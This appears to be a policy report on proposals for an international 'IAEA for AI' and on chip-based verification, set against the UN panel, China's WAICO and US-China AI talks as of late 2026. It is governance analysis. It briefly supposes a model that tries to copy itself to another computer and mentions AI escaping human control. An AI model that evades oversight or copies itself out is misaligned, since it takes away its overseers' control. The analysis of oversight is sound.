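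Suppliers gained more from the dependence that came afterwards. In 1977, when the United States pressed Taiwan over its suspected weapons work, most Taiwanese officials at one meeting concluded that they had to accept the American demands. They expected nuclear power to provide half of Taiwan's electricity soon, and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea gave up its weapons programme in the same decade, after the United States and Canada threatened its reactor supplies. Taiwan and South Korea also relied on American military protection, which Miller concedes makes them easy cases for his argument.

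Sweden's plan went wrong in a similar way. It had hoped to get plutonium for weapons as a by-product of its power reactors, but it relied on American heavy water, and by 1963 its officials had found that reactors using American enriched fuel made more financial sense. That fuel came with inspections, so a weapons programme would now have put Sweden's electricity plans at risk. This was one of the reasons Sweden gave up the idea of a bomb.

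A visible power programme also made secret weapons work harder to hide. Miller examined 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing weapons. The assessments underestimated the weapons work 15% of the time if the country had a power programme, and 52% of the time if it did not. Analysts were more suspicious of countries with power programmes rather than more accurate about them, since they also overestimated those countries' weapons work far more often. Such suspicion helps to prevent surprises but can also lead to false accusations. The sample includes only assessments that the government chose to release.

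Suppliers' leverage failed when they would not use it. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan in the late 1970s and then waived them because it had other priorities in the region. South Africa's leaders expected sanctions over apartheid to continue even if they gave up their weapons, so they saw little to gain by stopping. When the United States did insist, after the 1978 Act, almost all the countries affected were willing to discuss new terms, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's first annual report under the Act.

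Trading technology for oversight therefore seems to work best when the recipient has to keep buying what is supplied, such as reactor fuel, and when the contract requires inspection before anything is delivered. CIRUS met neither condition, because Canada and the United States handed over the reactor and the heavy water at the start and asked only for a promise. By the time they began to worry, they had little left to withhold. Training and published papers are the hardest to trade this way, because the supplier can never take them back. Kroenig's study suggests that help with enrichment and reprocessing is the most dangerous kind to offer. A country that can make its own fuel no longer needs the supplier whose inspectors it agreed to admit.

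## Proposals for an "IAEA for AI", 2023 to 2026, and the objections to them

People who call for an "IAEA for AI" may want an inspectorate for the most powerful AI systems, a club that shares AI with countries that keep its rules, or just a forum for national regulators to agree on standards. The IAEA does a little of each, so the phrase fits all three, and most of the public figures who use it have not said which they mean. The researchers Haydn Belfield and Cullen O'Keefe have worked out in much more detail whom an agency would admit, what it would check and what it would give its members.

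### What company heads and UN officials have asked for

OpenAI made the first prominent call for an "IAEA for AI" in May 2023. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and two colleagues wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for "superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than human experts. The agency they proposed could inspect systems, order audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how companies release their models. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites them as an example of AI policy borrowing from nuclear governance.

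UN Secretary-General António Guterres said the following month that he favoured an agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. Belfield lists the Pope among the other early supporters and admits that nobody had a substantive plan at the time.

Altman returned to the idea briefly at a summit in New Delhi on 19 February 2026. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA for international coordination of AI", and he especially wanted it to respond rapidly when circumstances change. The IAEA is an odd model for rapid response, since its Board took 20 months to turn a first draft of safeguards into rules for small reactors.

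In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi in Beijing, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, told reporters that the company would support a body led by the United States with China as a member (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). One way to build it would be to link the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation with the safety institutes that other governments are creating. OpenAI also wanted the United States to require government researchers to evaluate the most advanced models in a classified setting, but this domestic rule would not give foreign inspectors any access.

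Altman added a benefit for members in a Financial Times article on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". OpenAI's leaders had asked for an inspectorate in 2023, but this plan was closer to Eisenhower's original offer of technology in return for good behaviour, and it left open who would check that members followed the rules.

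In September, Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga to succeed Guterres, compared AI with nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). The longer version in the Lithuanian newspaper Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), does not name an agency. A-Baki said that the United States and China had to agree on the future of AI, and she admitted that the paralysis of the Security Council was a problem.

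Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that governments should agree on common baselines for frontier AI, common ways to verify risks, and eventually a framework with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he named nuclear energy, aviation and medicine as technologies people trust because governments held their makers to account.

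| Proposal | Who would join | What it would check | What members would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders, May 2023 | Not specified | Projects above a threshold of capability or computing power | Not specified |
| Altman, February 2026 | Not specified | Not specified | Coordination and a fast response |
| Lehane, May 2026 | The United States as leader, China and others | Not specified | Safer, more resilient systems |
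| Altman, July 2026 | Countries and companies, led by the United States | Whether members follow the standards, by unspecified means | Access to the technology |
| A-Baki, September 2026 | An agreement between the United States and China | Not specified | Not specified |
| Guterres, November 2026 | Not specified | Risks from frontier AI, by common methods | Shared baselines and safeguards |

OpenAI's 2026 plans put the United States in charge, but the US government does not want that role. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that the White House prefers to support American dominance in AI and does not want to give international bodies authority over standards that Russia and China could help to shape. In 1953 the proposal came from the American president, who, unlike companies and UN officials, could offer uranium, ask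 Congress to change the law and send negotiators.

### Belfield's agency and chip treaty

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, set out his design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (September 2024). It starts with national regulation. Governments would watch for training runs that use an unusual amount of compute, because nobody can be sure what a model can do until it is trained. In 2024 the usual threshold was 10²⁶ calculations, about five times what OpenAI had used for GPT-4. A company planning a larger run would have to tell its government and might later need to show that the run was acceptably safe. It would also have to protect the model from theft, report how it used its data centres and submit the finished model to independent tests.

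An International AI Agency would then write common standards for these national systems, check that countries were applying them, and promote research and wider access to AI. Belfield takes this combination of control and promotion from the IAEA's Statute.

Staff would first compare what companies had published with what they had promised. Later, auditors could send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips in a data centre. A late answer could mean that the chip was busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor would not learn what it was computing. If a company were secretly using 1% of the chips it had declared idle, one puzzle would have a 1% chance of reaching one of them, but 300 puzzles would have a 95% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

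Visits to data centres would come last. Belfield suggests that inspectors look only at randomly chosen chips or racks in the largest centres, to check whether anyone has tampered with the monitoring equipment. He keeps the visits narrow because companies fear for their trade secrets. The American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s for the same reason.

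A second treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would give countries a reason to comply. Its members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any country that did not meet the agency's standards, much as the NPT restricts nuclear exports. A registry would track each chip from manufacture to disposal, and Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start it. Timing a chip's reply to a signal could also help to verify its location. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is no more than 300 kilometres away. A reply from a chip 8,000 kilometres away would take at least 53 milliseconds.

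The treaty would not affect ordinary electronics, because it covers only about one in 400,000 chips. The covered chips also go out of date quickly, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying new ones. The United States had influence over Taiwan and South Korea for a similar reason, because both needed a continuing supply of American reactor fuel. Chips give less leverage than fuel, since an old chip keeps working but a reactor stops when its fuel runs out.

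Belfield thinks the most likely agency is one made up of American allies, without China. He cites the general hostility between the two countries, American fears of espionage and Chinese anger at the export controls on chips. He argues that the chip treaty would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips. But the controls that are supposed to attract members also help keep China out. The IAEA is such an appealing precedent because it included both rivals, and an agency without China would not.

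### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024) models the plan in *Chips for Peace* on Eisenhower's speech. Member countries would make three commitments. Each country would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, such as someone making a biological weapon with an AI system's help or people losing control of a system. The countries that profit most from AI would share the benefits. Members would also work together to keep dangerous systems away from countries outside the agreement, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing, and by protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

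The sharing is meant to compensate countries for the cost of regulation. O'Keefe lists subsidised use of AI models, help adapting them to local needs, reserved computing capacity, training and cash. He wants the recipients to help design the package from the start, because many people in poorer countries feel that the IAEA's assistance fell short of what was promised. That would avoid the mistake of 1954, when a handful of uranium producers and nuclear powers began drafting the Statute without the countries that were supposed to benefit.

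O'Keefe also sees the danger illustrated by India's CIRUS reactor, that a country can leave the agreement and keep the chips or model weights it has received. Access to a model that runs on somebody else's computers is safer to offer because the supplier can switch it off. But recipients may find this the least attractive benefit because it makes them dependent on the supplier. India feared such dependence in 1956, when it argued over who would control its plutonium.

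A central organisation would issue standards, which each member would write into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect or evaluate how well members were doing this, and members would review each other. Influential governments would also use their intelligence services and diplomacy. A country that broke the rules could lose its access to advanced hardware and software.

O'Keefe expects American allies to form the core, since they and the United States provide more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. He says the arrangement might at first resemble COCOM, the committee through which Western countries restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Eisenhower, by contrast, said Atoms for Peace had to include the Soviet Union. O'Keefe leaves open whether a country such as China could join.

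### Counting chips and judging safety

Lehane and Belfield both blur the IAEA's important distinction between safeguards and safety standards. Lehane described the agency as setting safety standards to prevent the spread of weapons, and Belfield compares shared methods of testing AI models to "IAEA safeguards for assessing nuclear safety". IAEA safeguards check that nuclear material is accounted for, not that a plant is safe, so inspectors could find all the material in order at a badly run reactor. The agency's safety standards are separate and not binding.

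An AI agency that counted chips would be doing something like the IAEA's safeguards work, but governments have refused to give the IAEA a job like deciding whether a model is safe enough to release. Judging safety is also harder for AI than for reactors. O'Keefe admits that what safety standards should contain is still an open question, because researchers do not yet know how to solve all the problems of controlling advanced AI. The IAEA's record is therefore good evidence that governments may accept outsiders who count things, but much weaker evidence that they would accept an outsider's judgement that a model is too dangerous.

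### Software copies freely, and uranium does not

Many sceptics point out that AI is software, which is easy to copy and hard to detect. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy calls an AI agency unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control.

Belfield replies that companies need huge physical plants to train the best models. Based on 2024 trends, he expected the largest training run of 2030 to need tens of millions of advanced chips and five gigawatts of electricity, as much as one of the biggest nuclear power stations produces. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for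 AI”*, agrees that chips should be much easier to monitor than nuclear supplies, because most advanced chips come from one company, TSMC in Taiwan, and the machines for printing them come from another, ASML in the Netherlands.

The IAEA's stocktaking method would work almost unchanged for AI chips. If a data centre starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000 and scraps 5,000, inspectors should find 115,000. If they find 114,500, they can ask where the other 500 went. Stocktaking can reveal a theft of plutonium because less of it remains, but the method fails for model weights because a thief can copy them and leave the original in place.

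Inspectors could therefore watch companies make a model, but they would have little control over it once it leaked or its developer published it. Altman said in New Delhi that very capable biology models will be openly available and could help people create new pathogens. An agency would have to act before a model leaked or was published, which makes the rules on security and testing in Belfield's plan more important than the inspections.

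Chips also reveal less about their owners' intentions than enriched uranium does. Few countries need uranium enriched to 90%, so making it raises the suspicion that a country wants a nuclear weapon. The same AI chips can be used to run a translation service, design a medicine or train a dangerous model. O'Keefe calls this the most glaring flaw in the comparison, and it is why Belfield's proposal needs some way to monitor how companies use their chips.

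Another difference is that physics sets a rough minimum for the uranium in a bomb, while the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls as methods improve. If that amount halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, far below the threshold for scrutiny. Belfield wants the threshold to rise so that the rules affect only a few companies, but a model that was dangerous at the old threshold would be just as dangerous once it took less compute to train. He concedes that his plan would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres less important.

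Brundage thinks an agency could track the ten largest data centres and the ten most capable models, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. If new abilities appear first in the largest projects, tracking those projects would give governments some warning before the abilities spread, but not the lasting control that the IAEA can have over a country's declared uranium.

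### Private companies lead the field

When Eisenhower gave his Atoms for Peace speech, American law required the government to own all fissile material. Today companies own the leading AI models, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites several critics who think this makes an agreement between governments a poor fit for AI.

Governments, however, can regulate companies. Belfield expects that international rules would need to cover only five to ten of the world's biggest firms. In June 2026, a US Commerce Department order restricting foreign access briefly forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw two models, as SiliconANGLE notes, and OpenAI agreed to release its next models first to government-approved partners. A government that can do this could also make its companies admit inspectors if it wanted to.

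O'Keefe thinks an agreement would be easier if companies build most frontier AI, and his plan works best in that case, because governments find it harder to regulate their own projects than other people's. Nuclear history supports this, since the great powers accepted rules for other countries' reactors long before they offered any of their own plants for inspection. Governments may still be lenient with companies they consider important to national security.

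The companies' enthusiasm for an agency also raises the worry that they will end up writing their own rules. Altman presents his forum as a check on the labs and on the commercial pressure that drives them to race. According to SiliconANGLE, analysts at the Brookings Institution think the G7 countries should accept the industry's offer to help with standards only if the resulting standards are enforceable.

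### Governments disagree about the danger

*Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) notes the common argument that the IAEA depended on agreement about the threat, which the atomic bombs of 1945 had made plain to everyone. Experts still disagree about whether, when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

Belfield answers that governments already agree on a good deal, and the first AI safety summit, in 2023, did recognise the possibility of "serious, even catastrophic harm". He also argues that tests of new models will supply the missing evidence. He expected those tests to show during 2025 how far AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

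The evidence has had some effect, though less than Belfield hoped. By May 2026, Anthropic's announcement that its Mythos model might pose a global cyber risk had shaken up White House AI policy, according to Claims Journal, and American officials were considering a regular channel for discussing AI with China. But the administration still opposed global standards in June. A demonstration of a model's capabilities may persuade a government that AI is dangerous, but not that an international body is the solution.

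The founders of the IAEA disagreed about the main nuclear danger. India thought it was the great powers' bombs, while the United States worried about new countries getting them. But they shared an interest in reactors. For AI, Brundage looks for a similar overlap in the risks that almost nobody wants, such as AI that escapes human control or makes biological weapons easy to build. He thinks governments could agree on minimum standards for these risks and audit everyone who has a very large amount of computing power. He says the weakness is that such rules might cover only the most extreme dangers.

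*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from stopping the spread of weapons. They doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like. This is plausible for a treaty as strict as the NPT, but the IAEA Statute of 1956 required much less of its members and came twelve years before the NPT.

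### Inspectors cannot stop a determined government

Iran is the standard example. Wasil recounts that the UN sanctions that followed the Board's 2006 report led to negotiations and then to a deal under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted extensive inspections. The deal took effect in 2016. In 2018 the United States withdrew and reimposed its own sanctions, but other governments continued to support the deal.

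Wasil finds the same weakness in the organisation that polices the ban on chemical weapons. It has stronger formal powers than the IAEA, including the right to demand an inspection at twelve hours' notice, but even stronger inspection powers would not have solved its problems with Syria and Russia. In 2021 it suspended some of Syria's rights as a member for breaking the ban, but Russia's support for Syria in the Security Council blocked tougher measures. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official investigation followed.

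Brundage, writing while Iran was under attack, observes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main conclusions about Iran, yet "bombs are still falling". He also describes a "last mile" problem, in which inspectors can measure large-scale enrichment but cannot easily find out whether a government has decided to build a weapon. The United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to do so. Similarly, an AI inspector might know exactly how many chips a company had but not that it had switched off a safety feature to speed up its research.

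Another concern is that an AI agency might have too little time to act. The nuclear deal with Iran was designed to keep it about a year away from a bomb, so that other governments would have time to react. Brundage thinks some dangerous changes to an AI system might take hours, minutes or even seconds, although nobody knows yet and the worst might take months. In 1946 Baruch thought even a year's warning was too short for a debate in the Security Council. If Brundage's shorter estimates are right, an AI agency could not rely on reporting violations to a political body and waiting for a decision. He suggests that trusted AI systems might do some of the auditing, which could speed up detection but not governments' decisions.

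Iran also provides the best reply to this objection. Although Iran had kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since June 2025, it and the United States turned to the IAEA when they reached an interim accord in 2026. UN Geneva's *Iran-US accord* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, welcomed the recognition of its "indispensable role", and UNB's *IAEA chief says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites under interim deal* reports that he expected inspectors to visit the enrichment plants. Inspectors had still not returned to the bombed sites by September, when the Board reported Iran again. The agency could not make the accord work, but two governments that had just been at war would have found it very hard to agree on another inspector.

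Wasil seems right to conclude that countries will comply at some times and not at others, and that an AI agreement should therefore aim to gain time for research on controlling advanced AI. He imagines the agreement might last 10, 30 or 50 years. On that view, an agency could be worth having even if a great power eventually withdrew.

### Which of the IAEA's tools would work for AI

Most people in this debate treat the IAEA as a single thing to copy or reject. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) instead examines 24 tools that the agency's safeguards department uses, without taking a side on whether there should be an AI agency. The tools draw on three streams of information: what governments report, what inspectors collect, and everything else, such as news reports and tips from other governments. For each tool, Krawec looks for equivalents in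 how AI models are developed and how compute is used, then assesses how complex the equivalent would be, whether countries would have to cooperate, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within about a year.

A database of public information ranks highest. The IAEA's system searches news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media for nuclear topics and adds new items twice a day. Software tags each item by country and facility, and analysts check the results. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and shipments of computing hardware. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies.

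Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating. Some governments tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore, or report more often than required. AI companies already publish "system cards" that describe a new model's abilities and risks. They could add known cases of misuse or the results of tests in which experts try to make the model misbehave, but they would choose what to disclose.

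The physical inventory, the itemised list of nuclear material that each plant must submit, is the tool that transfers worst to AI. The equivalent would be a confidential list of all the chips, servers and other hardware in a data centre. Krawec calls the idea conceptually sound but rates its feasibility as low, because it needs a central body with the power to demand the lists.

These ratings measure how easily somebody could introduce each tool soon, not how much it would reveal. The easiest tool would mostly collect what companies had already chosen to make public, while the hardest would produce figures that inspectors could check. The low rating for inventories doesn't count against an AI agency, since the main obstacle is that no such agency exists. The study's most useful finding may be how the tools work together. The IAEA trusts its conclusions because it can compare all three streams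 of information, so a false declaration has to match both the inspectors' measurements and the satellite pictures to go unnoticed. AI researchers could start on the public stream now, but without the other two they would have little to compare it with.

### Who would lead, and who would be inspected

Prestige and rivalry helped bring both superpowers into the IAEA, and the AI proposals reflect similar ambitions. Lehane said the United States had an opportunity to use its lead in AI, and O'Keefe argues that sharing the benefits of AI would serve American national security by offering poorer countries an alternative to Chinese development programmes.

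Such motives affect how other countries will read a proposal, though they do not make it insincere and did not prevent agreement in 1956. Lehane and Altman both want an American-led body, but neither has said whether inspectors from China, India or other countries could enter an American data centre. India objected to one-sided inspection in 1956. A plan to offer AI to countries that follow rules written by its producers could revive the conflict between "haves" and "have-nots" that the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich sees in the IAEA's founding.

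Exempting the leading countries from inspection would also do more damage in an AI agency than it did in the IAEA. The IAEA could be useful without inspecting the United States or the Soviet Union because its main task was to stop more countries from getting the bomb. Many of the dangers an AI agency is meant to prevent, including a race between companies and the loss of control over a new system, would arise first in the leading countries' laboratories.

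## What governments have set up for AI by December 2026

By December 2026, governments had begun three international efforts on AI: a scientific panel and a yearly forum at the United Nations, a treaty organisation in Shanghai led by China, and a dialogue between the United States and China. None of them has inspectors. National governments and the European Union can demand to examine a company's AI model, but only if the company does business under their laws.

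### The UN panel and forum

In October 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres appointed 39 advisers from governments, companies and universities to study how the world should govern AI. In their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they considered an international AI agency but decided not to recommend one yet. They thought that if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated, governments might need an institution that could monitor, verify and enforce, but they set no test for when that point would come.

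The advisers were more worried that most countries had no part in the discussion. They looked at seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. Most of their proposals were meant to close that gap, including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, a fund for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

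Governments agreed to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on its governance when they adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding text, at a UN summit in September 2024. Negotiating the details took almost another year. The General Assembly created the panel on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations' *Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, and the same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

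The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as delegates of their governments. The Secretary-General nominates them and the General Assembly appoints them. They assess existing research and write a yearly report, which may inform policy but not prescribe it. They cannot require a company or a government to give them anything, and military AI is outside their remit. The Panel receives no dues like those IAEA members pay, so it relies on the UN Secretariat and voluntary contributions.

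The United States opposed the Panel from the start of Trump's second term. The General Assembly approved the first members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. American opposition could not stop the Panel, but it limits what the Panel can learn, because a few American companies hold much of the important evidence about frontier AI and their government has given them no reason to share it with the UN.

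The members first met in person in Madrid in April 2026. They scheduled the launch of their preliminary report for 1 July so that delegates would have it for the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The Dialogue is designed to end with a summary by its co-chairs, so governments do not vote on a text or accept any obligations. The next one is due in New York in 2027.

The UN calls the Panel the first global scientific body on AI, which is true of its membership, but about a hundred experts, advised by nominees from some 30 countries, had already published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025. The Panel can add legitimacy, since nearly every government that voted on its members approved them. Governments that distrust a report from Western laboratories may accept the same findings from the Panel. If disagreement about the danger is holding back an AI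 agency, this could help, although a yearly report is slow for a technology that changes every few months.

### The organisation in Shanghai

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. For a year no other country formally announced that it would join. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to create it. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) lists 28 founding members: Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries. Asia Times (2026) also counts 28 partners, mostly from the Global South, so China is presumably the 29th signatory.

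The countries Stan names do not include the United States or any country in western Europe. Among them, only China, which proposed WAICO and hosts its headquarters, has companies close to the frontier of AI. Even if WAICO acquired inspectors one day, the most important laboratories they could visit would be in China.

China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI, which could cover almost anything. Stan's report mentions no inspectors, no budget and no number of ratifications needed for the agreement to take effect. The number of ratifications matters most for now, because the signatures alone may not be enough.

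WAICO's clearest result so far is political, since China has persuaded 28 governments to sign up to an AI organisation that the United States did not design. Guterres attended the ceremony, which suggests that he doesn't see WAICO as a rival to the UN's bodies, or at least doesn't want to treat it as one.

Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times think WAICO also alarmed Washington, and that the Trump administration sought talks on AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand after the Shanghai conference. American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in May, so WAICO was not the origin of the idea. But it may have made the talks more urgent, since Reuters first reported plans for an AI dialogue on 21 July, five days after the signing.

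In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, rejected any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control" for AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) adds that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Kratsios's objection would apply to WAICO and to most versions of an "IAEA for AI", although he was not talking about WAICO in particular.

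### How the American and Chinese governments began to talk

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. That November, President Biden and President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks resumed in a different form under President Trump. During the Beijing summit of May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two delegations would set up a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) also reports Bessent's opinion that China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead.

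The next step came in the trade talks on 20 September, when Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The American side proposed that the two countries set up a system to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end of a report on economic matters.

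Public worry about AI was growing that month. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they would slow down some of their development, and both companies' leaders briefed the UN Security Council on the risks. But ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned when announcing the slowdown that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead.

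Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and at the end each government published its own list of what they had agreed. Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "communication channel" for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

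Neither list defines an incident. Suppose a Chinese company finds during a test that its new model has tried to copy itself to another computer, and the company stops it. Nobody outside the company is harmed, but the American government would want to know. If China reported it, it would be admitting that one of its companies had nearly lost control of a model, and it would reveal to a rival how capable the model was. China could easily decide that this was not an incident. If the model had escaped and begun attacking foreign banks, China would find it harder to avoid giving a warning, but the warning might come too late.

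Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that some people compare the U.S.-China AI channel to a Cold War "red telephone". The comparison is apt in that the 1963 hotline between Washington and Moscow let each side explain itself in a crisis but gave neither a way to check what the other said. As late as 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not specify who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert.

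### Has the dialogue met?

On 24 September, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States had held their first AI dialogue during the New York trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The American list is consistent with this account because it refers to the "next exchange" rather than the first.

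It is less clear whether a second meeting took place in November. The Chinese list puts the next exchange "in November 2026" and the American list puts it "by November 2026". On 10 November Bessent said Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had already suggested that the "next exchange" might mean this leaders' meeting.

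Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the Chinese account of the meeting does not mention a session of the dialogue, and Bessent did not describe one in his reported remarks the next day. The leaders' conversation may count as keeping the governments' promise, but if they promised a working meeting of people who test AI models, there is no good evidence yet that they held one.

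The choice of officials is also a weakness. Trade negotiators led the September talks, and they had tariffs, farm exports and investment to settle in the same meetings. This helps by giving AI a regular place on the agenda, but either government could hold up work on AI safety to get its way on trade, and a trade dispute could stop both.

### What each government said about Shenzhen

The two governments agree that they discussed AI but describe the results differently.

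| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", a term both leaders had agreed to use | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange after September | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed | Agreed |
| Safety rules | "Minimum guardrails", which Trump did not define | Closer communication to guard against AI's safety risks |
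| Human control | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must always remain under human control |

The American and Chinese accounts differ even on a small matter like the name. The White House reported that Trump and Xi had agreed to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Xinhua, China's official news agency, kept using "artificial intelligence", both in its September list and in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

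The same caution applies to the most important result of the Shenzhen meeting, which rests on an American official's description of a private conversation. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In Xinhua's account, Xi called for human control of AI in general, with no mention of the military. The two governments have not published a joint text. China may well agree with Bessent's version, which is close to what Xi had affirmed with Biden about nuclear weapons.

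Bessent also described the agreement in three different ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first spoke of humans being involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without a human. These are different promises. If a general ordered an attack by a hundred drones that chose their own targets, it would satisfy the last version because a human launched it, but violate the first because no human was involved in choosing the targets.

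Any of the versions would be hard to verify. An inspector can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium, but a weapon that needs a human's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an army could remove the requirement by changing the software. Even with the requirement in place, an officer with five seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is hardly making the decision.

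Trump was vaguer about civilian AI. He told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails, but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. In September he had also expressed reluctance about new guardrails. This position seems unlikely to lead to an inspection agreement soon.

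The United States and China continued to compete over AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese customers rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which "makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together".

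That is probably right about the near future. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the more hopeful view of analysts who saw no breakthrough in September but thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

### The network of safety institutes

Governments' most technical cooperation is between their AI safety institutes, which employ researchers to test advanced models. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. A year later, an international network of institutes launched in San Francisco. Its ten members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, and did not include China.

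The network has no treaty or membership dues. Each government pays for its own institute, and the amounts differ widely. Britain began with £100 million for the team that became its institute, while all the members and their outside partners together pledged just over $11 million at the network's launch for joint research on AI-generated content. The members compare testing methods and run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model to see whether their results match. Any future agency would need methods that give consistent results, because it could not enforce a safety standard that two competent laboratories measured differently.

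In late 2024 the British and American institutes also jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release. They could do this because the companies had agreed. A company can refuse, limit the time for testing or withhold information about how it built the model.

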